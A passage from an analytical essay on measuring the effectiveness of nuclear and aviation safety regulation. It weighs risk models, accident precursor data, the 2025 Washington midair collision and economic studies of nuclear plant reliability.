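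Lévêque also considers the defence that the observed rate lies within the models' stated uncertainty. He cites an NRC assessment of the Surry plant in Virginia, for which experts put the 90 percent range at 6.8 in a million to 1.3 in 10,000. He converts the upper limit to one accident in 769 reactor-years, but the correct figure is about one in 7,700. The observed rate of roughly one in 1,300 is therefore well above the range.

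Omitted hazards are a more convincing explanation. Early assessments covered only failures that began inside the plant, and EDF left earthquakes and floods out of both its first and its revised studies of its 900-megawatt reactors. Analysts usually assumed that a plant would get its power back within 24 hours, but Fukushima had none for 11 days. Analysts cannot include hazards they have not thought of, and adding any missing hazard can only raise the calculated risk.

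Analysts can also include a hazard and get its frequency badly wrong. For Fukushima, a Japanese research institute put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at less than 1 in 50,000 a year. Historical research suggests six such earthquakes along that coast since 869, or about one every 200 years. Engineers had set the seawall's height at six metres by doubling the height of a three-metre wave from 1960. The 2011 tsunami was more than ten metres high. Stones on the hillsides, some over 400 years old, marked how far inland earlier waves had reached.

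Old designs also explain some of the gap. Many of the core melts happened in the industry's early years, and designs and safety standards have since improved. The record may therefore overstate the risk from today's reactors, although old reactors can stay in service for 40 years, as Fukushima shows.

The remaining explanation is optimism. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from an anti-nuclear campaign group, reports the physicist M. V. Ramana's criticism of claims such as Areva's figure of one core-damage accident per EPR in 1.6 million years. Lévêque doubts that the industry deliberately chooses favourable numbers, because safety authorities and independent experts have examined these studies for many years. That defence is reasonable where the examination is thorough, but Zheng and colleagues' account suggests that Japan's is not. Bizet and Lévêque describe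 a less deliberate optimism, in which analysts assume that operators comply fully with safety standards.

### Combining the two estimates

Bayesian methods offer a way to use both kinds of evidence. The analyst starts with the PRA estimate and revises it in the light of actual accidents. If t is the PRA rate, s is the weight given to it in reactor-years, and k accidents have happened in n reactor-years, then:

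combined rate = (s × t + k) ÷ (s + n)

Lévêque takes a PRA rate of 6.5 in 100,000 and gives it the weight of 25,000 reactor-years, which amounts to adding 1.6 imaginary accidents. The record supplies 11 melted reactors, counting three at Fukushima, in 14,000 reactor-years:

(1.6 + 11) ÷ (25,000 + 14,000) ≈ 1 in 3,100

The combined rate depends heavily on s. It would be about 1 in 1,500 with a weight of 2,500 reactor-years and about 1 in 9,700 with a weight of 250,000. Analysts can derive s from the experts' stated uncertainty, but critics of PRA think the experts are overconfident, so the two sides would still disagree about the value of s.

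Bizet and Lévêque present this Bayesian approach, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque had developed, but their own proposal is different. They argue that past accident frequencies are not true probabilities, because reactors and regulators differ and each accident changes safety standards. In *Ambiguity Aversion and the expected cost of Rare Energy Disasters* (2016), they describe their method as "non-Bayesian". It keeps the optimistic and pessimistic estimates separate and weights the expected cost under each:

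expected cost = α × cost in the worst case + (1 − α) × cost in the best case

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and represents how cautious the decision-maker wants to be. For an EPR in Britain, the worst-case cost is about €1.70 per megawatt-hour, or €7 including wider economic damage. This calculation may help a government decide whether nuclear power is worth its risks, but it does not help an evaluator determine which accident rate is right, and α is unrelated to how well a regulator performs.

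### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set an even stricter numerical standard. The FAA expects any safety-critical system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. A single test unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing the required rate with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand units running in parallel.

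Aircraft manufacturers instead test individual parts and multiply the failure rates of backups, so their calculations have the same weakness as a reactor's event tree. A dispute over hazard calculations for the Boeing 737 MAX later became central to accident inquiries.

The tests are also open to question. To check that an engine can survive hitting birds, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture. According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), experts still argue over the species, number and speed of the birds. Any test differs from real flight in many ways, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. Small misjudgements are tolerable for most products, but not when the claimed failure rate is one in a billion hours.

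### Downer's aviation paradox

Downer concludes that nobody should be able to predict the extreme reliability of jetliners from tests and models. Yet jetliners have turned out about as reliable as the calculations implied. If aviation regulators can predict reliability this way, it seems natural to trust nuclear regulators who use similar methods.

Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that aviation regulators do not really rely on the calculations. They know how earlier aircraft have performed, check that the changes in a new model are modest, and infer that it will be about as safe. He compares this to judging an infantry rifle by how often it has jammed. Three conditions make this inference possible.

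Aircraft designs change slowly. Manufacturers have refined the same basic airframe for almost 70 years. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were expected to save a lot of fuel, but manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

Service experience is vast. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so rare faults come to light.

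The aviation industry studies its failures and corrects them. Two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954 because stress had cracked the fuselage at the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had failed to reveal this problem. Airliners have had rounded windows since. Downer calls such disasters epistemic accidents, which are accidents caused by mistaken beliefs hidden in the tests and calculations. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the same idea to explain the fuselage failure on an Aloha Airlines flight in 1988.

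The conditions depend on one another. Lessons from accidents are often about small details, such as how metal fatigues around a particular pattern of rivets, so they are useful only for later designs that keep those details.

About 400 reactors were operating before Fukushima, far too few to confirm the claimed accident rates. They belong to several types and generations, and builders adapt even similar reactors to local earthquake and flood risks. The nuclear industry does learn from accidents, but it has fewer to learn from than aviation does, and the lessons transfer less well. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that the reactor designs involved had little relevance to plants elsewhere. Downer points out that if so, years of safe operation at one plant are also weak evidence about another.

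Downer concludes that nuclear regulators depend on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. Reactors are therefore probably less reliable than calculated, and governments should plan more seriously for meltdowns. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to other technologies that could cause catastrophes, including deep-sea drilling.

### Concorde

If slow change explains the safety of jetliners, a radically new airliner should be less safe even under the same regulators. Downer tests this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed a new wing shape, special alloys, unusual landing gear and a movable nose so that the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They flew from 1976 to 2003 and had one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000.

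Downer puts Concorde's total at about 50,000 flights, which gives a fatal crash rate of 1 in 50,000. That is at least ten times worse than the rate for ordinary airliners. The total may be too low, since 50,000 is roughly the number usually given for British Airways alone, and Air France flew Concorde too. Doubling the total would give a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is still very poor.

However, a single crash is weak evidence. An aircraft that crashed once in a million flights would have a 5 percent chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights, and a 10 percent chance in 100,000. Concorde had no fatal crashes until July 2000, so before then the same method would have made it look perfectly safe. Downer has better evidence from Concorde's design, which housed the engines in pairs. The rules forbid this on other jetliners, and he says it contributed to the crash.

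### Replies, and the French fleet

Some historians of engineering think that arguments like Downer's would also count against technology that works. Walter Vincenti describes engineering as a search for what is useful, and Edward Constant observes that most technology works most of the time despite imperfect tests. Downer accepts this for ordinary products, but he replies that a claim of one failure in a billion hours is a claim to near certainty, so even slight doubts about the tests matter. I find no answer to this in the critics' position, since everyday reliability is too low to be evidence about such rare failures.

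Downer's claim that designs change slowly is easier to dispute. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composite materials as a radical innovation. Downer answers that their view only shows how conservative the industry is, since the military had used composites for decades. But he also says that military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, so their record could not establish a rate near one failure in a billion hours. If a change as large as composites counts as stability, it is hard to say in advance which new design would count against his claim.

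Service experience also confirms less than Downer suggests. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 55 years to accumulate a billion hours. Airlines' records can show that an aircraft type rarely crashes, but they can seldom verify the billion-hour figure for one system on one model. To verify it, analysts have to pool data from similar systems across models, which again assumes that designs change little.

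Reactor operation provides more relevant data than meltdowns alone. Plants have many pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough for analysts to estimate their failure rates from operating data. In this respect, parts of a PRA are more like the rifle example. Operating data help much less with rare floods, or with combinations of failures that have never occurred at any plant.

A standardised fleet weakens Downer's contrast further. EDF's 57 reactors were built in a few series, so a fault at one can lead to corrections at many others. That gives France some of aviation's design stability and much of its capacity to learn. But the French fleet would still have to run for more than 500 years without an accident to show that its accident rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Flood and earthquake risks also differ from site to site, even where the reactors are similar.

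Standardisation also has a drawback, because reactors of the same design can share a hidden fault. Lévêque notes that an accident at one may reveal a problem in the others. In recent ten-year safety reviews of France's 900-megawatt reactors, EDF had to make major changes to bring them closer to the EPR, including adding equipment to contain a molten core. The changes should make the reactors safer, but they make the earlier operating record a less exact guide to the modified plants.

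### Judging a regime from a model

A PRA can partly estimate what would have happened under different rules, which accident records do not show. An analyst can run the model with and without the equipment that a rule requires and compare the results. In the invented plant, a rule requiring the steam-driven pump would cut the estimated frequency of core damage from 1 in 5,000 reactor-years to 1 in 500,000, or to 1 in 85,000 when shared causes are counted. The estimate is only as good as the model, but it can show which of several rules would probably help most.

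This is an estimate of what the rule would achieve if operators followed it, and a PRA usually assumes that inspections and penalties will make them do so. Suppose inspections became lax and poor maintenance raised each system's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 30. If the systems failed independently, core damage would become about 11 times as frequent with no change in design. The calculated frequency would stay the same until someone updated the failure rates.

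Zheng and colleagues recommend feeding operating data back into each plant's probabilistic risk assessment at its ten-year review. This would reveal some kinds of decline in safety, though perhaps years late, but not that a company had ignored evidence about tsunamis.

Risk calculations for aircraft have the same limit. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, attributes the failure to a simple and preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance, and considers it an ominous anomaly for an industry with aviation's record. A calculation based on the aircraft's design could not have detected such an error.

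An evaluator can learn more about a regime from how it handles its models than from the accident rates those models produce. Useful evidence includes whether the regulator checks operators' assumptions independently, whether it requires them to state the uncertainty, and whether plants change when an assessment reveals a weakness. Japan's regulator does badly on independent checking, according to Zheng and colleagues, even though the country's utilities report some of the lowest core damage frequencies in the world.

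## Near misses and accident precursors

Precursors are events and faults that could have led to an accident but did not. They supplement the evidence from accident counts and calculated risks because they are common enough to count and, unlike most accident sequences in a risk assessment, have actually happened.

The NRC has measured accident precursors since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which pioneered the method. In 1978, a committee reviewing Rasmussen's reactor study had recommended that the NRC apply the same kind of analysis to events at working plants. The Three Mile Island accident the next year made the work urgent, because nobody knew how close other plants had come to core damage.

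### From an event report to a probability

American nuclear operators must report any event that departs from the terms of a plant's licence or weakens a safety function. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute", since the NRC's resident inspectors would notice a missing report and the penalties are severe.

Reviewers at the Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of criteria, such as a shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or a failed safety system. About 85 percent of reports meet none of the criteria and get no further review, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). An NRC analyst examines the rest. If a quick estimate can't rule out an event as a precursor, the analyst enters it in the agency's risk model of the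 plant. For about half of all precursors, the NRC adopts a risk rating it has already given to an inspection finding.

If the event disturbed the reactor, the analyst calculates a conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would damage the core. The calculation assigns a probability of one to the event and to any equipment failures that occurred. Equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, because otherwise every event that stopped short of an accident would score zero.

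In the invented plant from the discussion of event trees, the diesel generators and the steam-driven pump each fail 1 time in 100, and either can keep the core cool when outside power is lost. If the power fails and the generators start, the event's score is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the generators also fail and only the pump keeps the core cool, the score is 1 in 100.

Often a fault comes to light without any disturbance. Suppose a test reveals that the generators could not have started at any time in the past 90 days. The plant loses outside power once in 50 years, so the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that period:

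(0.02 × 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01) × 90/365 ≈ 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classifies an event at a reactor as a precursor if it carried at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage, and a fault as a precursor if it raised that chance by at least 1 in a million. Precursors are "important" from 1 in 10,000 and "significant" from 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

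At some plants, the threshold is higher for events that disturb the reactor. Such an event counts as a precursor there only if it is at least as dangerous as a lasting loss of the feedwater or the condenser that normally carry away the reactor's heat. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire. The reactor shut down automatically, the fire damaged a second transformer, and half of the plant's safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. Four months later, a loss of outside power at South Texas was rated at 4 in a million but counted as a precursor because the threshold there was lower.

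The rule keeps routine shutdowns out of the statistics, but it is most lenient towards plants where a loss of normal cooling is most dangerous according to the model. A simple count of precursors is therefore a poor way to compare plants.

### Results up to 2024

Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Reviewers screened out 141 and analysts examined the other 24. There were ten precursors that year, including one that inspectors identified without an event report. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators. One faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant counts twice because the NRC assesses each reactor separately. Nine of the ten precursors had been rated by the time of the report, all below 1 in 100,000.

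From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The NRC tested for trends in the overall rate and in eight subgroups, and found only one, a decline at boiling-water reactors. Two precursors scored 1 in 10,000 or more, and both were losses of outside power. The main exception to these favourable results was diesel generators, which accounted for 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the record set in 1990–1992.

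The last significant precursor in these records occurred in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the lid had deteriorated. If the lid had given way, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and pumps would have had to draw that water from a sump and return it to the core. But debris could have clogged the sump's screen, and the high-pressure pumps might have failed while recirculating the water. The NRC put the combined effect of these problems at 6 in 1,000, though a count of accidents in 2002 would not include them.

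The NRC released the next set of results, its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in June 2026. A separate staff paper, *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (King, 2026), found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for that report in fiscal year 2025. Significant precursors are included in the same report, so there were probably none up to September 2025.

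### What the trend says about the regulator

By 2018 the rate of precursors had been falling for a decade. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) cited this decline as a sign that the agency's oversight and licensing remained effective. By 2024 the overall rate no longer showed a statistically significant decline, and the agency drew the same conclusion from the lack of an increase.

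Good oversight would produce a low, flat rate. But on this reading only a rise would count against the NRC, and a rise could easily go undetected in its data. By the formula used earlier for accidents, detecting a doubling between two equal periods takes about 68 events, so the 74 precursors of the past decade are barely enough. If the rate had risen by half between the first five years and the last five, such a test would miss the rise more often than not.

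The count also depends on what operators report. Before 2019, they filed 300 to 400 reports a year, roughly twice as many as in 2024. Analysts can't tell from the totals alone whether plants had fewer faults or judged fewer of them reportable. Studies of inspections have found that closer scrutiny can also change how much plants report. Operators usually don't have to report the failure of one of several parallel backups, so analysts may not learn that two such failures overlapped. In 2018 the NRC also revised its screening criteria to remove as many reports as possible at the first stage without losing real precursors.

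Other changes to the models raise scores. In 2018 analysts began to include earthquakes for all faulty equipment, and in 2020 they added high winds. Some faults that counted in 2024 would therefore have fallen below the threshold in 2015, so a flat trend could hide a real improvement. Most of the models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, and analysts have to judge those separately, using whatever information the operator has supplied.

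Another weakness of the annual precursor count is that it includes a fault only after someone finds it. Of the 90 precursors between 2009 and 2018 that involved faulty equipment without a disturbance, 26 percent had existed for at least ten years. The count therefore partly measures when people discovered old problems, and faults in plants today may not appear in it until the 2030s.

Even a precisely measured trend would not show what would have happened under a weaker regulator. Operators lose a great deal of money when a reactor shuts down, so they might have made their plants more reliable anyway.

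### Why the probabilities do not add up to an accident rate

Analysts can estimate an accident rate by adding up precursors' scores and dividing by reactor-years, and the programme's first reports included estimates based on precursors. From 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979, analysts estimated that severe core damage would happen once in about 430 reactor-years. From 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981, they estimated that it would happen once in about 6,250 reactor-years. They attributed the fall to more reliable systems and extra protection, much of which the NRC had required after Three Mile Island. The reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no average rate.

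Adding up the scores counts some of the risk more than once. In a million reactor-years, the hypothetical plant would lose outside power 20,000 times and have core damage twice. The near misses during that time would score as follows.

| Event | Number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power lost, generators work | 19,800 | 0.0001 | 1.98 |
| Power lost, generators fail, pump works | 198 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

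The scores add up to almost four accidents, twice the true number, even though the model of the plant is perfect. Every loss of power gets a score for the chance that the generators and the pump will both fail. When the generators do fail, that event gets a much larger score for part of the same danger. Generators found broken during tests would add still more to the total.

The total also leaves out events below the threshold, undiscovered faults and hazards that are not in the model. These omissions lower the total, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out the double counting.

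The NRC publishes a yearly total as an index of risk. This is a more modest use of the total, because an index can be biased and still show a change. But the two most serious of the 74 precursors account for about 65 percent of their combined risk, so chance affects the index nearly as much as it would affect a count of two events. The index showed no trend over the decade, but it could hardly have shown one unless the change had been enormous.

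Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the programme's methods changed. It began with a few generic event trees for all American reactors and moved to models of individual plants in the 1990s, and its criteria for choosing events changed repeatedly. Sattison concludes that inferring overall trends in risk from the reports would be inappropriate. The scores for individual events are more useful because they help engineers decide which events deserve attention first.

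### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Aviation relies much more on voluntary reports. Many airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program, through which crews report their own mistakes and hazards they notice. Anyone whose report is accepted gets immunity from adverse action. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. Pilots can also file confidential reports with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. FAA guidance encourages organisations to let staff disclose errors without fear of reprisal, except for intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

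A regulator that grants immunity for voluntary reports gives up some chances to punish carelessness, but it hears about mistakes that no inspector would have seen. The number of reports is a bad measure of safety, because it may rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when crews come to trust the system.

In flight-data monitoring, an airline's analysts search recorded flight data for departures from safe limits, such as flying too low. They can therefore find events that pilots did not notice or report.

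Since 2007 the aviation industry and the FAA have combined safety data in a shared database, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, to find hazards before they cause an accident. Airlines, manufacturers and others submit their data voluntarily. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit, analyses the data and returns the results to the participants.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines flight about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001 and the first fatal crash of a major US airline in about 15 years. Until then, the accident record had given little reason to worry about American airspace.

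The helicopter was following Route 4, a low-level route along the Potomac that the FAA had placed near the approach to one of the airport's runways. Controllers kept traffic moving by letting helicopter pilots spot and avoid airliners themselves. The Black Hawk's crew said they had the airliner in sight, but they had not positively identified it. They were also flying above the route's maximum altitude.

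The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents independently of the FAA, concluded in its final report a year later, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), that the risk of a collision had been apparent in several sources of data. The shared database contained encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport going back to October 2021. The FAA also had records of aircraft positions, which it used to map such encounters from January 2018 to February 2025. The FAA therefore produced the map after the crash, but nearly all of the data existed before.

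Controllers and other helicopter operators had also repeatedly raised concerns about the danger, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). An essay in the technology journal The New Atlantis, *If the Reagan Airport crash was "waiting to happen," why didn't anyone stop it?*, cites confidential reports that pilots filed in 1991, 1993, 2006 and 2013, in the first of which the pilot wrote, "Here is an accident waiting to happen."

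The FAA had been monitoring collision risk, but its analyses combined all the traffic at each airport instead of examining helicopters separately, so Reagan National did not stand out. A senior FAA official acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that this monitoring had missed the airport's dependence on pilots seeing one another. The FAA was also supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, which might have corrected the omission, but it did not do so regularly.

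The Army and civilian helicopter operators also did not routinely learn when their aircraft had triggered an airliner's collision-avoidance system to order its pilots to climb or descend. They neither contributed to nor received information from the FAA programme that pooled confidential reports from controllers and airline crews.

The Army brigade responsible for the helicopter had no flight-data monitoring and no reporting programme that offered immunity, although a Defense Department instruction required both. Its commanders could not know that a helicopter had flown above the route's altitude limit unless the FAA or a crew told them. Yet in November 2024, two months before the collision, an Army inspection rated the battalion's safety management 94 percent compliant. The NTSB could not determine how the inspectors arrived at that score.

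Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. The New Atlantis points out that the public mostly hears about predictions of disaster that come true, while many others lead to a repair in time or never come true. Authorities have too few resources to act on every warning. To test fairly whether the data predicted this crash, someone would have to examine every airport's records without knowing where the collision happened and count how many looked equally alarming.

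I think the criticism of the FAA still holds despite this objection, because the case against Route 4 did not depend on statistics alone. The New Atlantis cites a *Washington Post* analysis which found that the published helicopter and airliner paths were only 15 feet apart vertically at their closest point. Anyone with the two charts could have seen that this margin was too small for aircraft under manual control. The FAA also had a remedy available, since it restricted helicopter flights immediately after the crash and removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts in March 2025.

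An essay in The New Atlantis attributes the delay to the FAA's limited power over the military and the officials its helicopters carried, both of whom would have been inconvenienced by closing the route. The essay adds that the agency could not easily reduce the number of airliners because Congress had kept adding flights, and that staff came to regard close encounters as normal. This explanation is plausible, though the essay appeared two weeks after the crash and its account of motives is largely inference. The NTSB's findings support part of it. Reliance on visual separation had gradually become normal, and the airport's arrival rate was unsustainable.

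### Collecting precursors and using them

Washington had plenty of recorded precursors, so the regime would have scored well on a measure of how much safety data it collected. It failed at the next step, when someone with the authority to change a route should have examined the relevant records and changed it. An evaluator should therefore follow individual warnings through the system. For a sample of serious precursors, the evaluator can check who received the analysis, how long they took to respond and whether the hazard became rarer afterwards. This requires access to internal records, but it can be done without waiting for an accident.

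The NRC's precursor programme has some advantages. The agency's research office analyses events independently of the staff who license plants. It sends each precursor analysis to the operator, which has 30 days to comment, and then publishes the result. The NRC's inspection ratings are usually based on one failing at a time, but the programme also looks for separate faults that overlapped, as they did at Davis-Besse, where the overlap accounted for much of the danger.

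An operator may receive an analysis and still not fix the problem. The NRC names ineffective corrective action programmes, the systems plants use to fix known problems, as one of the two most likely causes of the past decade's precursors that involved inspection findings.

The diesel generators would be a good case for checking whether the NRC uses the data it collects. Their recent failures equal the worst three years in the programme's history, but they show "no trend" in the ten-year test, and the overall count remains close to its lowest level. Averages across all traffic similarly hid the risk from helicopters in Washington. The NRC has at least noticed the generator failures and published the figure, so an evaluator can ask what it has required operators to do about them.

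## Before-and-after studies and natural experiments

The NRC's precursor counts can't show what would have happened under a weaker regulator. To estimate that, economists study changes in how plants or airlines were governed, comparing safety before and after a change or comparing the firms it affected with those it did not. These comparisons need many events, so economists use a more frequent proxy for accidents, such as unplanned outages. From 1976 to 1991, the United States had one core melt in a commercial reactor, while 47 of its plants had about 3,600 unplanned outages in total.

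### Unplanned outages after Three Mile Island

The NRC responded to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 with an action plan that mainly targeted operator error, through redesigned control rooms and more training. It also inspected plants more closely and required more detailed reports of abnormal events. In the late 1980s, its monitoring led to multi-year shutdowns at plants it considered unsafe. The utilities set up their own monitoring body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Together, these efforts changed the industry a great deal. The number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988, and training staff grew eightfold in a decade when the number of plants grew by 66 percent.

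David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, examined whether plants also ran more safely. They measured safety by unplanned outages because more than 70 percent of them began with a scram. A scram at high power puts severe stress on equipment, which may cause further failures. Each scram also relies on a shutdown system that could fail. If scrams become routine, operators may stop following emergency procedures properly.

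Simply counting outages per year would have been misleading. Plants spent more time out of service in the 1980s, and a reactor that is already shut down cannot have an unplanned outage. The risk also varies while a plant is running. It is high in the first days after a restart, then falls, and rises again if the plant runs for a long time. David and colleagues therefore divided the record into 5,349 operating spells, each a stretch of running between two outages, and modelled the hazard, which is the risk of an unplanned outage at time t for a plant that has run without interruption until then:

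h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α + βx)

Here h₀(t) is the pattern over time that all plants share, and x describes the circumstances of the spell, such as the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. α has a separate value for each plant in each of three periods, so comparing a plant's values shows how its risk changed. A spell that ended in a planned shutdown counts as time survived without a failure.

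| Period | Mean risk of unplanned outage (1976–1979 = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 1.00 | |
| 1980–1985 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 1986–1991 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.56 |

Between the first period and the last, risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none. The biggest falls were at the plants with the highest initial risk. Palisades in Michigan started with 2.13 times the average risk and ended at 0.89 times the original average. Of the 15 plants with the lowest initial risk, only three improved significantly. In the last period, the worst plant still had more than eight times the risk of the best.

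### What caused the fall

The study has no comparison group because the NRC's new requirements covered the whole industry and every American utility with a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980. Meanwhile, the plants aged and their staff gained experience. David and colleagues say they cannot determine how much of the fall came from the reforms, but they point to two patterns that suggest the reforms mattered.

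The timing of the improvement fits reforms that took years to complete. Earlier studies of nuclear plants' output had found that improvement slows sharply after about ten years of operation, but in this sample outage risk fell more after 1985, when the plants were entering their second decade or were well into it. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of periods, because the midpoints of the first two are five years apart and those of the last two are six. Allowing for this, risk still fell faster in the later years, by about 7 percent a year compared with about 4 percent at first. The acceleration can't be used to separate the effect of the NRC's work from that of INPO's, since both were under way at the same time.

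Improvement was also concentrated among the worst plants, where the NRC and INPO had most reason to intervene. A sceptic could attribute this to regression to the mean, because some of the plants with the worst records in the 1970s had been partly unlucky, and their luck would tend to even out. David and colleagues reply that the best plants should then have got worse, but their risk hardly changed.

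This reply is weaker than it looks, because average risk halved over the same years, so a plant whose risk stayed level was getting worse relative to the others. Risk at Oyster Creek in New Jersey rose from 0.59 to 0.71 on the scale in the table, from well below the average at the time to well above it. The pattern also depends on measuring falls in absolute terms. Risk at Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin was among the lowest at the start and fell by 62 percent, slightly more than at Palisades, but the absolute change was too small to be statistically significant.

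Luck can't explain the fall in the average, however, because the sample included every plant above a certain size that was operating by 1976, not just those with bad records. A more serious rival explanation is that utilities prevented unplanned outages to save money. At the 27 plants that improved significantly, having fewer of these outages saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. But utilities had the same incentive before 1979, and something made them act on it more effectively afterwards.

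The results also show how much depends on the operator. In ten of the sample's 11 groups of neighbouring reactors run by the same utility, the reactors did not differ significantly in risk or in how it changed. Neighbouring reactors usually had the same design as well, so management probably doesn't fully explain their similarity. But reactors of similar size, age and make under different utilities were sometimes at opposite ends of the range, even though all the utilities answered to the same regulator.

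The study provides strong evidence that American plants ran more reliably after the accident, and reasonable evidence that the combined response to it helped. It provides very little evidence that the NRC's rules helped on their own.

### Longer licence reviews

Plants under one regulator may still receive different amounts of scrutiny. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, measures scrutiny by how long American reactors waited for an operating licence. Reviews grew much longer in the 1970s, as environmental groups and state governments began to intervene in them. Reactors whose review took 1 percent longer later reported 0.4 percent fewer low-level safety incidents a month, after allowing for their technology, their age, and economic and political conditions. If the same relationship held for large differences, a review twice as long would be associated with about 24 percent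 fewer incidents.

This comes closer than most studies to measuring the effect of regulatory scrutiny itself, but Benson says the data and methods do not credibly identify cause and effect. For example, a utility that took great care over its application might also have taken great care in running its plant.

A 1971 federal appeals court ruling looks more like a natural experiment. It required the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, to write its own environmental impact statements for new plants. Reactors licensed before the ruling had waited an average of 21 months for an operating licence, while those under review at the time waited 46. The ruling had nothing to do with how safe those reactors were. But some of the extra time presumably went on environmental paperwork, so even a clear difference in later incidents would be poor evidence about safety reviews. The wait for operating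 licences also kept growing through the 1970s, well after the commission had adjusted to the ruling.

### The sale of half the reactors

From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, as Davis and Wolfram describe in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012). The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, whereas the new owners earned the market price and lost that income whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected better management.

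Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions with a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change at the reactors that were sold and subtracts the change at the reactors that were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unsafe events fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.7 at the rest:

(0.6 − 1.0) − (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2

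The estimated effect of the sales is 0.2 fewer events a year. The first subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two groups, and the second removes nationwide trends, such as better equipment or stricter NRC inspection. The remainder is the effect of the sales if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. An evaluator can check whether the groups moved together before the sales, but not whether they would have continued to do so without them. The assumption is fairly plausible because states deregulated to change how electricity was priced, not in response to reactor safety.

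Hausman compared initiating events (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman calls the estimates noisy, because even these events are infrequent, but says that they held up under several versions of the analysis. The sold reactors also increased their output by about 10 percentage points, so they ran for more hours in which something could go wrong.

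Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the result for initiating events. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and the method, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was not significant in data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in a short *Comment* (2019) in the same journal.

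The dependence on two years is a real weakness. Half of the sales had taken place by 2001, so if new owners had made reactors safer, the benefit should have appeared in other years too. But Lei and Tsai's article concerns only one of the four measures, and an insignificant estimate does not prove that the effect was zero. Neither side found that the sales made reactors less safe. That is probably as much as the evidence supports, and it answers the original fear that competition would cause an obvious decline in safety.

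The effects of the sales are harder to identify. The buyers assembled large fleets, and three companies came to control a third of American nuclear capacity. *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity* (Lei, Tsai and Kleit, 2017) reports that owners of deregulated reactors were also more likely to raise their maximum power, in some cases by up to 20 percent. A difference between the two groups could come from the price of electricity, the experience of a larger operator or the new equipment.

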